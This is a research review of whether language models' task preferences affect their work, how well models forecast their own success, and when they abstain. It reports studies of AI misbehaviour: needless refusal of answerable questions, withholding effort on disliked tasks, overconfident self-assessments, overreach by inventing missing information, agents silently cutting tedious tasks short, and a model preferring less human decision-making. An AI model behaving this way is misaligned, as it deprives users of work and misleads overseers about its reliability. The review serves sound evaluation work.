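Zhou and Ackerman (June 2026) had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations from Chinese, which can vary in quality more than a yes-or-no answer can. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's piece won. The researchers compared pairs of prompts that were identical except for the outcome, which came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. For example, the sponsor might fund the rescue of 60 people in one prompt and the rescue of one cockroach in the other.

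A panel of three other language models compared the two pieces in each of 8,400 pairs, in both orders, without being shown what the sponsor had promised. The panel judged 54% of the pairs to be ties. The table leaves out ties, so 50% means that neither side did better.

| Comparison | Share won by the first side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
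| Plea to do well against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |

The plea's effect shows that the experiment could detect better work. If the judges could not tell a good essay from a slightly better one, or if the models always wrote as well as they could, the preferred outcomes would have won about half the time however much the models cared about them. But the same models, on the same kinds of task and with the same method of judging, produced visibly better work when the prompt asked for it. The estimated effect was about 208 Elo points for the plea and about 8 for a preferred outcome. The interval for preferred outcomes extends to about 25 points, so the results are compatible with a small effect but not with one anywhere near the size of the plea's.

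The plea may have won partly because it made the outputs longer, though. It added an average of 17 words to essays and 66 to incident reports, and the judges tended to favour longer pieces. Translations have less room to grow, and the plea won only 61.8% of translation comparisons, against 84.0% for essays. The experiment is therefore less sensitive for translation than for the other three tasks. Preferred outcomes had almost no effect on length, adding less than one word to the average essay and about two to the average incident report.

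Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations for the result, including that the stakes were too low. If so, preferred outcomes should have won more often when the two outcomes were further apart in the model's ranking. The researchers found no reliable trend, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no outcome attached.

This check is less conclusive than the main result. The interval around the trend allows a rise of about 12 percentage points from the smallest gap to the largest. When the researchers sorted the pairs into ten groups by gap size, the group with the largest gaps also had the highest win rate, 57.3%. Each group had fewer than 400 decided pairs, so chance could explain much of that, but there may still be an effect when the gap is very large.

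Another explanation is that the models wrote without reasoning first, so they had no chance to consider what was at stake. When the researchers switched reasoning on for the essays, preferred outcomes still made no difference. The researchers did not repeat this test for the other three tasks.

The models might also have been doing their best already, even for outcomes they ranked low. To test this, the researchers compared work for high-ranked outcomes with the ordinary work that had lost easily to work done in response to the plea. The work for high-ranked outcomes won 48.6% of the time, so the models had room to improve and did not use it.

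The models may also not have believed the promise, since no real sponsor would save 1,000 people from a terminal illness in return for a good essay. Their work was somewhat worse when the promised outcome was one that most people would consider harmful, so they were not simply ignoring the sponsor. But that does not prove they took every promise seriously, and an experiment with a real donation would be more convincing.

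Results on other tasks were similar. The models solved 57.7% of programming problems when a high-ranked outcome was at stake, 59.5% when a low-ranked one was, and 57.3% when no outcome was at stake. Smaller checks on mathematics, general knowledge and image generation showed no reliable advantage either.

Promises of money have also failed to improve accuracy. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models eight short tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers and copying distorted text. Offering pay for each correct answer had no detectable effect. But average accuracy was already 90% or more on four of the tasks, which left little room for improvement. A limit of 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, also restricted how much extra work a model could do. And the study did not establish that these models prefer being paid.

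### Why might the effects be so small?

Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may override preferences. Developers reward models for helping whoever asks, so a model may answer a question properly even if it disfavors the cause. This would explain why preferences appear in advice, where several answers can seem helpful, but hardly at all in reading questions, where only one answer helps.

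The effect of the plea in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment rules out one version of this idea. If training made models do their best on every request, asking them to try hard would not have improved their work so much. But training may still give a model a usual level of effort that doesn't depend on who benefits. An instruction can raise that level, perhaps because developers also reward following instructions. To test this, researchers could repeat the experiments on copies of one model with different amounts of helpfulness training. If the explanation is right, preferences should affect the work more in copies with less of this training.

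The preferences may instead be shallow. A model trained on a lot of text about pandas and cockroaches can rank them consistently without treating the ranking as a goal. Slama and colleagues think their results probably reflect learned associations of this kind. Zhou and Ackerman go further and conclude that the usual methods of ranking outcomes do not find "desires" that motivate a model the way similar preferences might motivate an animal.

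The steering experiments are some evidence against the strongest form of this view. In Gemma, one internal signal affects which task the model chooses, what it refuses, and what it reports about a document. Gilg and colleagues gave the model long business documents with nothing wrong in them and pushed the signal down on one passage. In 49% of trials, the model then raised ethical problems that did not exist. The rate was 2% when they pushed the signal down on a neutral passage elsewhere. False alarms are defects in the work, so a large enough change to a preference signal can make work worse. But the artificial change may be far larger than the ordinary difference between a task the model likes and one it doesn't. The experiment also tested how the model evaluates the material in front of it, not what it would do for the sake of a distant outcome.

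A third possibility is that the experiments missed the situations in which preferences matter. The reading questions allowed only "True" or "False", with no explanation and as little reasoning as the settings permitted, so the model had hardly any effort to withhold. The writing tasks allowed more, but the model wrote each piece in a separate conversation, so effort on one took nothing away from another. A preference ranks one thing above another, and it may have little effect until the two compete. Tasks often compete in the letting office, where a model with a fixed number of tokens for a morning's inbox can use more of them on the complaint and fewer on the invoices. None of these experiments gave a model two jobs and let it divide its effort between them.

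The choice of models may also affect the results. Zhou and Ackerman left out the most advanced models because of the cost, and Slama and colleagues kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. Wang and colleagues found that preferences become stronger and more consistent in more capable models, but nobody has shown whether the effect of those preferences on performance grows as well.

More than one of these explanations could be true, and the existing data can't separate them. The idea that preferences matter only when tasks compete seems the most useful to test next, because it concerns how offices use models and can be tested without access to a model's training. The results so far support only the fairly narrow conclusion that when a model has a single task, its opinion of who will benefit makes little difference to the quality of its work.

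### Does disliking the task itself matter?

Neither study shows whether the letting office's model sorts names badly because it dislikes sorting. Slama and colleagues, like Zhou and Ackerman, kept the task the same and changed who or what would benefit. A model that disliked translation would have disliked it equally for both of the sponsor's outcomes, so comparing them would have shown no effect of that dislike. The claim that models work better on the tasks they prefer is therefore largely untested.

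Wang and colleagues varied the task, but they recorded choices and did not grade the work. They argue that more capable models put more effort into activities they choose freely. Part of the evidence is that these models wrote longer free essays, while their answers to ordinary questions stayed about the same length. However, the trend in essay length was not quite statistically significant, and longer essays are not necessarily better.

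No study from 2026 appears to have assigned a model ordinary tasks that it avoids when given the choice, then tested whether it performed below its ability. Nahum and colleagues come closest, but impossible tasks may explain the link they found between motivation and grades.

Related evidence comes from models arguing for positions they disagree with. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 moral and political questions, sometimes defending their own view and sometimes the opposite one. They persuaded the judge more often when they defended their own view. But when another model compared the arguments directly, it gave higher ratings to those that went against the debater's own view, especially for clarity and relevance.

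The judge in the debates was also a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. If it shared many of the debaters' moral views, they would have persuaded it more easily when they were sincere, even without arguing any better. The direct comparison does not support the idea that models write worse when they disagree with what they are writing. But holding a belief is different from preferring a task. When Carro and colleagues asked the models which side they would prefer to defend, they tended to pick the side that the judge was supposed to favour, even if it was not their own.

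Models don't always do dull work badly, either. In the experiments by Belotti and colleagues, the models averaged 100% on adding three numbers and 94% on decoding letters with a table, but only 27% on counting the zeros in a grid of 150 digits. All three tasks are mechanical, so tedium can't explain the difference. Counting items in a large grid is a known weakness of these models. Each task was short, however, and tedium might still hurt performance on longer ones, such as working through a list of 160 names.

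The claim is hard to test because nobody can directly compare the quality of a sorted list with that of a notice. *Social Priors* offers a partial solution, because its 30 tedious and 30 creative tasks each come in versions with different beneficiaries. If researchers graded the finished work, they could estimate the effect of the beneficiary by comparing versions of the same task. They would still need another way to separate dislike of a task from its difficulty.

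A researcher could test this by changing the preference while keeping the task the same. A prompt could tell the model that it hates alphabetizing, but the model might then do the job badly because it was playing the part. To avoid this problem, the researcher could steer the model's internal preference signal up or down on the words of the task, then grade the alphabetized list. The steering would have to be gentle, because strong steering damages the text whatever the task. When Gilg and colleagues doubled a steering strength that had left nearly all of Gemma's answers coherent, 97% of the answers became incoherent. Steering at the same strength in a random direction would show how much of any decline came from this kind of damage.

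A simpler test needs no access to the model's internals. If a model holds back on tasks it dislikes, a plea to do well should improve its performance more on those tasks than on tasks it likes. Zhou and Ackerman already measured how much a plea helped each of seven models on four writing tasks, so they would only need to have the same models choose between those tasks. Four tasks are too few to settle the question, however, and a plea can also help more on one task than another because the model has more room to improve or because the judges reward length. With 50 or more tasks, scored by a program where possible, researchers could compare liked and disliked tasks on which the model's scores without the plea are equally far from perfect.

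## Do models know what they are good at?

If a model always chose the task it expected to do best, its preferences would match its competence as long as its expectations were accurate. Systematic errors in those expectations would create a gap. Self-assessment also matters because researchers and firms often ask a model how good it is at a task instead of testing it. This is risky because models' ratings of their own skills in Hua and colleagues' careers study correlated at only 0.22 with experts' ratings. Newer studies compare models' forecasts of their own success with their actual results.

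### Calibration and discrimination

A model's forecasts are well calibrated if its stated chances match how often it succeeds. For example, it should complete about 70% of the tasks that it gives a 70% chance. Its forecasts discriminate well if it gives higher chances to the tasks it will pass than to the tasks it will fail. The usual measure of discrimination is again AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen task the model passes has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen task it fails. Ties count as half, as in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), so a model that gives every task the same forecast scores 0.5. Perfect discrimination scores 1.

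To measure calibration, researchers group forecasts of similar value, such as those between 70% and 80%, and compare each group's average forecast with its success rate. The average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group, is the expected calibration error.

A model can have either quality without the other. Suppose two models each diagnose ten boiler faults from emails, and each gets five right.

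| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance for the five it gets right | 50% | 90% |
| Stated chance for the five it gets wrong | 50% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.45 |

Model A's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a manager can't use them to decide which diagnoses to trust. Model B is overconfident, because its forecasts average 85% and it succeeds half the time. However, its forecasts perfectly separate the good diagnoses from the bad ones.

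A model that ranks tasks by expected success needs only discrimination. If it overestimates its chance of success on every task by the same amount, the ranking stays correct. Calibration matters when the model has to decide whether to attempt a task.

### When to attempt a task

Suppose a correct diagnosis gains the letting office 1 point, a wrong one costs it 3, and passing the email to an engineer counts as 0. If the chance of success is p, the expected result of an attempt is

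p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is positive only when p is above 75%. In general, if a failure costs L times as much as a success gains, the threshold is L/(1 + L).

With this rule, Model A attempts none of the ten diagnoses and scores 0. Model B attempts all ten, because even its lower forecasts are above 75%, and scores 5 − 15 = −10. With corrected forecasts, it would attempt only the five it gets right and score 5. Underconfidence can also lower the score. A model that gave those five a 60% chance of being right would skip them and miss out on 5 points.

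Most tests don't penalize wrong answers more than missing ones, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, which must be an error).

### Forecasts of coding work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning because a model could have used it to solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't.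 More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks that require changes to several files in a real program. A separate copy of the same model read the code and made a forecast before the work began, and another made one after seeing the finished change.

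| Model | Actual success | Average forecast before | Average forecast after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

If a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 3, Gemini's initial forecasts imply a total of +96 points for attempting all 100 tasks. With 22 successes and 78 failures, the actual total would have been 22 − 234 = −212.

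Seeing the finished work did not improve discrimination, meaning how well the models told their successes from their failures. In one case, a model first forecast a 45% chance of success because it didn't know the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a plausible but wrong solution, it raised its forecast to 82%. The general pattern may be due to chance, though, because each model had few successes. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2 Codex's discrimination score of 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

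Overconfident forecasts were far more common than underconfident ones. On failed tasks, 62% of forecasts were 70% or higher, while on successful tasks only 11% were below 30%. Rescaling GPT-5.2 Codex's forecasts after the work reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so it can't improve discrimination. A firm with a record of past results can use rescaling to correct a model's general optimism, but this won't help it tell which jobs will fail.

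People's confidence is also an imperfect guide to whether they are right. *CogBattery* (2026) compared how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones in people and in 54 models, most of them fairly small. The AUROC was 0.714 for people and 0.573 for the models.

### Do models act on their estimates?

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models contracts that paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for a wrong one, so accepting was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 50%. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own forecasts, and fell short mainly because those forecasts were too high. However, each model stated its forecast and its decision in the same reply, which makes it easy to keep the two consistent.

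*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring GPT-4o's confidence separately, using the probabilities it assigned to its answers. In predicting whether GPT-4o would decline a question, this confidence was about ten times as strong as measures such as the question's difficulty.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested self-assessment through models' choices instead of their forecasts. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate has done on earlier questions, then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate. If it can assess itself, it should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong. Many models did this to some extent, and newer ones did it more. But after accounting for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, the correlation between a model's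 earlier correctness and its choices never exceeded 0.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team scored higher than either the model or its teammate would have alone, by 5 to 9 percentage points.

Some of the failures were due to habit. OpenAI's models nearly always answered too many questions themselves, and some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. *Nudgeability* (2026) offered models a free tool that was always right, and they still answered between 19% and 96% of problems themselves, depending on the model and the task. In most of the experiments with open models, they used the tool more often on problems they would otherwise have failed, but typically by only about 6 percentage points. Better self-assessment alone would not fix this underuse, because using the tool on every problem would have given the most correct answers.

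### Knowledge of itself or of the task?

A model could make good forecasts of its own success by judging how hard a task is for any AI, without knowing anything about itself. For the original contracts, Barkan and colleagues used only tasks that all the models had passed or all had failed, so general difficulty was enough to tell the two groups of tasks apart.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 to predict their own accuracy in 23 academic subjects. When the models saw only a description of the test, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.06 with their results. Showing them the exact questions raised this to 0.43, but their predictions of how "capable AI agents in general" would do on those questions correlated almost as well with their own results (0.40). Each model's results correlated much more strongly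 with the other models' measured accuracy (0.83).

This test could reveal little about self-knowledge, because the models mostly found the same subjects hard. Only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to individual models. This overlap makes the 0.06 more surprising, since a model could have done well just by identifying which subjects are hard for AI in general. A manager would learn more about a model's weak subjects from other models' test results than from asking the model.

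*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates differences between tasks from differences between attempts at the same task. It tested two small Qwen models in a simulated household. Early in the work, the models' confidence distinguished easy tasks from hard ones well (AUROC of about 0.83), but at the start of an attempt it could not predict which of several attempts at the same task would fail (0.53 and 0.40). Distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones is the relevant ability for choosing between kinds of work, but a manager who needs to know whether a particular answer, such as a list of names, is correct needs the model to predict failure on individual attempts.

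### Overreach

Abstention is researchers' term for declining to answer or act. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, such as how much medicine to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram and the question omits the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without that training, often because they invented the missing information.

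These questions test whether a model notices that nobody could answer them, which is different from recognizing that a task is beyond its own ability. The models tested also date from the period of GPT-4o and o1. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 263 pairs of office-style tasks. In each pair, the model should complete one task and stop or ask for clarification on the other, which differs by a single detail. A model that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and one that acts at random gets at most 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5%. Some models stopped too late, for example by cancelling a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

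Models sometimes overreach even when they seem to recognize that they can't answer a question. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found signs inside reasoning models that they had recognized a problem as unsolvable but answered it anyway. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) asked models questions whose answers nobody could know yet. The share of questions on which a model committed to an answer ranged from 0% to 100% across models and did not track capability. A single instruction could make a model's answers consistent with its own judgement again. These results look more like a tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measure separately from ability, than like ignorance of one's limits.

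### Needless refusal

Models can also make the opposite error and decline work they could do. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. Declining reduces false answers, but a model that declines this often may also withhold many correct ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that models readily declined moral reasoning questions, even though they did better on these than on the science and mathematics questions. Training to be careful about moral questions might explain this better than low confidence.

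In an informal test posted on a web forum, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better at multiplication than it had forecast. The tester asked it to solve 12 problems by hand, with numbers ranging from three to fourteen digits. Given a plain request, the model put its chance of solving the longest problems at under 0.5%, solved four problems and gave up. It got all 12 right after the tester told it that another copy had done so, demanded full effort, and required it to check each answer by a second method. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 also did much better on the hardest problems than they had forecast, but they stopped showing their working, so they may have used a calculator.

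The test was very small, with 12 problems of one kind. The author ran each version of the prompt four times, dropped an outlier and averaged the rest. The model's low forecasts were correct for the plain request, where it did give up, but they underestimated what it could do when pushed. In a separate question about multiplying nine-digit numbers, its stated confidence rose from 0.1% to between 15% and 25% when the author added that it would have to prove it.

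The result seems to conflict with the overconfidence on coding tasks. One possible explanation is that models repeat what people have long said about AI systems, that they are good at code and bad at long arithmetic. That would fit Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models' self-descriptions are mostly generic.

### Experience and training

Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row and told it the result of each one it accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from accepting most contracts to accepting about half, and its profits rose even though it got no better at telling which ones it could complete. Its forecasts were already better than chance, so being stricter led it to turn down more bad contracts than good ones. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made almost no profit. Every model's average forecast of its chance of success stayed above 50%, although it could complete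 only half the contracts.

Progress within a single task improved forecasts less consistently. In the same study, ten models updated their forecasts after every step of 499 longer coding tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues found that forecasts usually fell during the work, but by about as much on successful tasks as on failed ones. The eight models in *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), which tests agents that act in physical settings, did better. Their forecasts started near complete success and moved towards the true result, though calibration errors of 9% to 35% remained at the end. This may be because a misplaced object is easier to notice than a hidden bug.

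Training can produce larger improvements. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, had small open models attempt each problem five times to find out which ones they could solve. They then trained the models by rewarding them for correctly deciding, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. On a measure that gives equal weight to both kinds of decision, where 1 is perfect, Qwen3-4B improved from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science. It still solved the problems as well as before.

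Another version of the training had the model imitate correct decisions with explanations from a stronger model. Qwen3-4B then chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems and was able to solve 81.8%, but matching the overall success rate was not enough. Only 79.0% of its decisions were right, so it would have done better by attempting every problem. When it was trained with rewards instead, 87.8% of its decisions were right.

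Training can also change the ability that the model is supposed to assess. When Yang and colleagues trained models to produce only the correct decision, the models' problem-solving fell to about a third of its original level in mathematics and a fifth in science, so they measured each model's ability again after training. Blandfort and Pawar also found that training models on records of the models' own behaviour taught them to predict the recorded behaviour but changed how they behaved.

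*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that training can also teach a model to follow a stated confidence threshold, so a firm could ask for more caution when mistakes are expensive. It is less certain that such skills carry over to new tasks. Yang and colleagues found that theirs carried over in the cases they tested. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) improved answer selection on one trivia dataset but did not establish that models can abstain reliably across datasets.

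### The newest models

Most of the evidence on how well models forecast their own performance on long tasks comes from models that have since been replaced. Results for the newest models mainly cover when they decline to answer. In *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026), models investigated crimes using the records of a simulated city. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol abstained on the shooting cases, where every model that answered lost points. They also abstained on a task about identifying homes, which most models solved. Each model ran each kind of task only once, so the results can't show how often these models would abstain on either kind.

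There is more data on factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that penalizes wrong answers but not abstention. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67. Much of this improvement may come from knowing more answers, which raises the score even if a model is no better at recognizing what it doesn't know.

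Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, so it answers about 12% wrongly. That is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right. But a model can also have a low rate because it declines too often. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, for example, at 8%.

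Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.2 has the higher net score when a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains. If a wrong answer lost three times as many points, Fable 5.2's score would fall to about 43, and Gemini 4 Carbon would beat it by answering half the questions correctly.

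## Should a model's preferences decide what work it is given?

For most office work, a model's preferences should not decide what work it is given, because an employer gets more good work by giving each job to the model that tests best at it. Preferences are still worth measuring, because they can affect what a model does when its instructions leave it room to choose. They may also matter for the model's own sake, if a model can be well or badly off.

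### The case for matching

Hua and colleagues write that a mismatch between interest and competence can harm people's well-being, and they extend this argument to language models. They found that models' interest in a task was almost unrelated to their competence at it, and they suggest that closing this gap could be "equally vital" for models and for how well models function at work.

Hua and colleagues' argument is less rigorous than it looks. The two human studies they cite concern the fit between a person and a job, not between a person's interests and skills. A bookkeeper who loves bookkeeping but does it badly fits the job well in the first sense, despite a large mismatch between interest and skill. As a remedy, Hua and colleagues suggest aligning models' roles with their capabilities, which an employer can do without asking what the models like.

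A better argument for following models' preferences is that people who like their work tend to do it better, so models might too. Psychologists have studied this link in people for decades.

### Interest and performance in people

*Vocational Interests and Performance* (Nye, Su and colleagues, 2012) combined 60 studies containing about 568 correlations. People's interests predicted how well they performed and how long they persisted, both at work and in education. Congruence, the match between a person's interests and the work, predicted performance better than interest scores alone. *Are you interested?* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2011) had also found that interests predict performance, but the two analyses reached different conclusions about how useful congruence is. *Interest congruence and performance* (2017) addressed this disagreement with 92 studies and 1,858 correlations.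 The average correlation with performance was 0.32 for congruence and 0.16 for interest scores alone.

A correlation of 0.32 is useful to an employer with many applicants, but it accounts for only about 10% of the variation in performance. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 60% of the people with above-average congruence will also perform above average, compared with 50% by chance. For a correlation of 0.16, the figure is 55%.

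Hua and colleagues' claim was about well-being, for which the human evidence is weaker. In the University of Houston's *Job Interest Not a Big Predictor of Job Satisfaction*, the psychologist Hoff reports that people more interested in their jobs are only slightly more satisfied with them, and that interest seems to matter more for performance, raises and promotions. The link to satisfaction may be stronger than it appears. *Misfit matters* points out that earlier studies rarely separated jobs that offer too much of something from jobs that offer too little, a fault much like the one Edwards found in difference scores. Michigan State University (2026) describes a study that followed more than 8,000 adults for 11 years and found that their interests predicted later outcomes not only in work but also in relationships and community life.

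None of the correlations between congruence and performance controls for skill. People often become good at what they like, so part of the 0.32 correlation may come from skill. An employer therefore can't use it to decide what to do with a worker who likes one job and is better at another, which is the only case where it matters whether work is assigned by preference or by competence.

### Do the causes exist in models?

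People whose work matches their interests are thought to be more motivated and persistent, and to work harder, according to *Career Interests*, a guide from the American workforce-development centre QIC-WD. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that scores on a single interest scale correlated more strongly with performance in training (0.26) than with job performance (0.14), and correlated at −0.19 with the intention to quit.

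Language models generally don't learn much on the job. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so sorting a thousand lists of tenants doesn't make it better at sorting the next one, unless the office keeps notes for it or someone trains it on the results. The developer usually decides what a model practises. Interest could matter more for a system that chooses its own training tasks, since it might practise only what it likes.

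A model can refuse a job or abandon it halfway, which is partly like quitting. But it can't resign, so the firm never has to recruit and train a replacement for a bored model.

Models come closest to human behavior in their persistence. GPT-4o would not write out a thousand French numbers at once but did so in blocks of twenty, and a person who found the job dull might do much the same. Even here the evidence is thin, because experiments that promised models a preferred outcome found little or no effect on the quality of their work, and researchers have not properly tested the effect of disliking the task itself.

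### The case for competence

Suppose the letting office has two models and two jobs, checking a contract and writing an advertisement for a flat. The success rates in this table are invented.

| | Contracts | Advertisements | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | Advertisements |
| Model B | 60% | 65% | Contracts |

If each model does the job it prefers, A writes the advertisement and B checks the contract, and the expected number of successes is

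0.70 + 0.60 = 1.30.

If the office assigns by competence, A checks the contract and B writes the advertisement, which gives

0.90 + 0.65 = 1.55.

Across 100 contracts and 100 advertisements, that is 155 good pieces of work instead of 130. To make up the difference, letting the models do what they prefer would have to raise their success rate by 12.5 percentage points per job. The clearest accuracy gain Slama and colleagues found when a preferred cause stood to benefit was 0.6 points. That experiment varied who benefited and not the task, but the effect of liking the task would have to be about twenty times as large as that gain to change the decision.

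Model A is better at both jobs, but it should take the contract because its lead there is 30 points, compared with 5 for the advertisement. If its lead were the same on both jobs, the two arrangements would give the same total, so the office could follow the models' preferences.

The jobs may not be equally valuable. If a good contract is worth v good advertisements, assigning by competence is better by

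0.30v − 0.05,

which is positive whenever v is above one sixth. Following the models' preferences would pay only if an advertisement were worth more than six times as much as a contract.

A model that dislikes contracts might do them worse in daily use than in a test with careful prompting. But A's success rate on contracts would have to fall from 90% to 65% before the two arrangements were equal. The office can check this by testing A with its everyday instructions, since the results will include any harm caused by the dislike.

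The office should test both models enough times to trust the difference. With 20 attempts by each model at each job, the estimated advantage of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.20, so it could easily be due to chance. With 100 attempts, the standard error falls to about 0.09. Asking the models how good they are can't replace testing, because they assess themselves poorly.

A firm can also run a second copy of the better model, which it can't do with a person. Two copies of A would achieve 0.90 + 0.70 = 1.60. Model B is then worth using only if it is cheaper or faster, which doesn't depend on its preference for contracts.

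### When the model has a choice

In the example, the office decides everything. But firms increasingly give a model a goal and let it work out the steps, so the model makes some of the decisions a manager would otherwise make.

An agent that orders its own work may leave the jobs it likes least until last. This does no harm if it finishes everything, but if it has a fixed token budget, it may have too few tokens left to do those jobs well. An agent that delegates may keep the notices and pass the lists to another model, which helps only if the other model is better at lists. Many models also choose the shorter version of a tedious task when they can, so the office may receive 40 names with no indication that there should have been 160.

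The best evidence that models' preferences affect their work comes from advice. Slama and colleagues found that models' advice about donations closely followed their own rankings, so a manager who asks a model which tool to buy, or which jobs to automate, may get its preferences along with its judgement. A human should therefore make the final decision. When Anthropic made models choose between having a human decide on high-stakes advice and being more helpful to a user, Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, chose the human 74% of the time, compared with an average of 93% for earlier models.

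Another danger, which Wang and colleagues mention, is that someone could exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences. Suppose an agent can pay to exchange jobs, and prefers notices to lists, lists to plumbers and plumbers to notices. Another party could charge it a small fee for each exchange, so that after three fees it would be back at the job it started with. Economists call this a Dutch book. It requires an adversary and an agent with something to spend, so a letting office is at little risk from it at present.

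### An audit for an office

An employer can find out whether any of this affects its own work by carrying out the following steps.

1. List the jobs the model does, described as they actually reach it, with their files attached. Note which decisions the model makes for itself, since its preferences matter little on jobs where it makes none and something else checks the result.

2. Test competence on each job. Use clear instructions, suitable tools and a fixed way of marking the results, then repeat the test with the instructions the office uses every day. A large difference between the two scores means that the office is getting less than the model can do.

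3. Measure choices. Show the model two jobs at a time, tell it to pick one and do it, and run every pair in both orders. Six jobs make 15 pairs, so ten trials in each order come to 300 choices. Include the option of doing neither. Tell the model truthfully who will use the result. The office could also borrow the no-reader version from *Social Priors* to see whether the ranking changes.

4. Flag the mismatches, keeping the original scores beside them. A job that the model likes and does badly needs a human check or a different worker. A job that it dislikes and does well needs a check for missing or careless work.

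5. Try effort instructions on the flagged jobs and on a few others for comparison. For the tenants, the instruction might be that all 160 names must appear and that the model should count them before it finishes. If such instructions help much more with disliked jobs than with liked ones, the model may have been holding back.

6. Sample finished work from ordinary days, because a model may behave differently in a test. If one list in ten is cut short, a random sample of 29 lists has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it is one in twenty, the sample needs 59. The checker should look at the end of long documents, where shortcuts are most likely.

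7. Repeat the audit whenever the model changes.

The last step is easy to neglect, but preferences can change considerably from one model to the next. Anthropic wrote families of tasks that differed only in one respect, such as difficulty. All the Claude models in the comparison liked moderately difficult tasks best. But Claude Mythos 5 preferred the hardest versions to the easiest, Claude Opus 4.8 had the opposite preference, and Opus 5 had no clear preference between them. Opus 5's ranking of 3,640 realistic tasks agreed more closely with Mythos 5's (0.88) than with that of Opus 4.8 (0.78), the model it replaced. Opus 5 also had a new liking for tightly constrained problems, such as a puzzle whose answer is the puzzle itself.

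A small office that doesn't have time for all seven steps should keep the competence tests and the samples of finished work, because these measure what it is paying for. Measuring the model's choices helps explain or predict problems, but the office doesn't need to fix anything if the model does a job properly despite disliking it.

### What the European code says

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for measuring propensities, though for a different purpose. Developers can follow the code to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. The chairs who drafted it assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. A letting office that uses such a model has no duties under this chapter.

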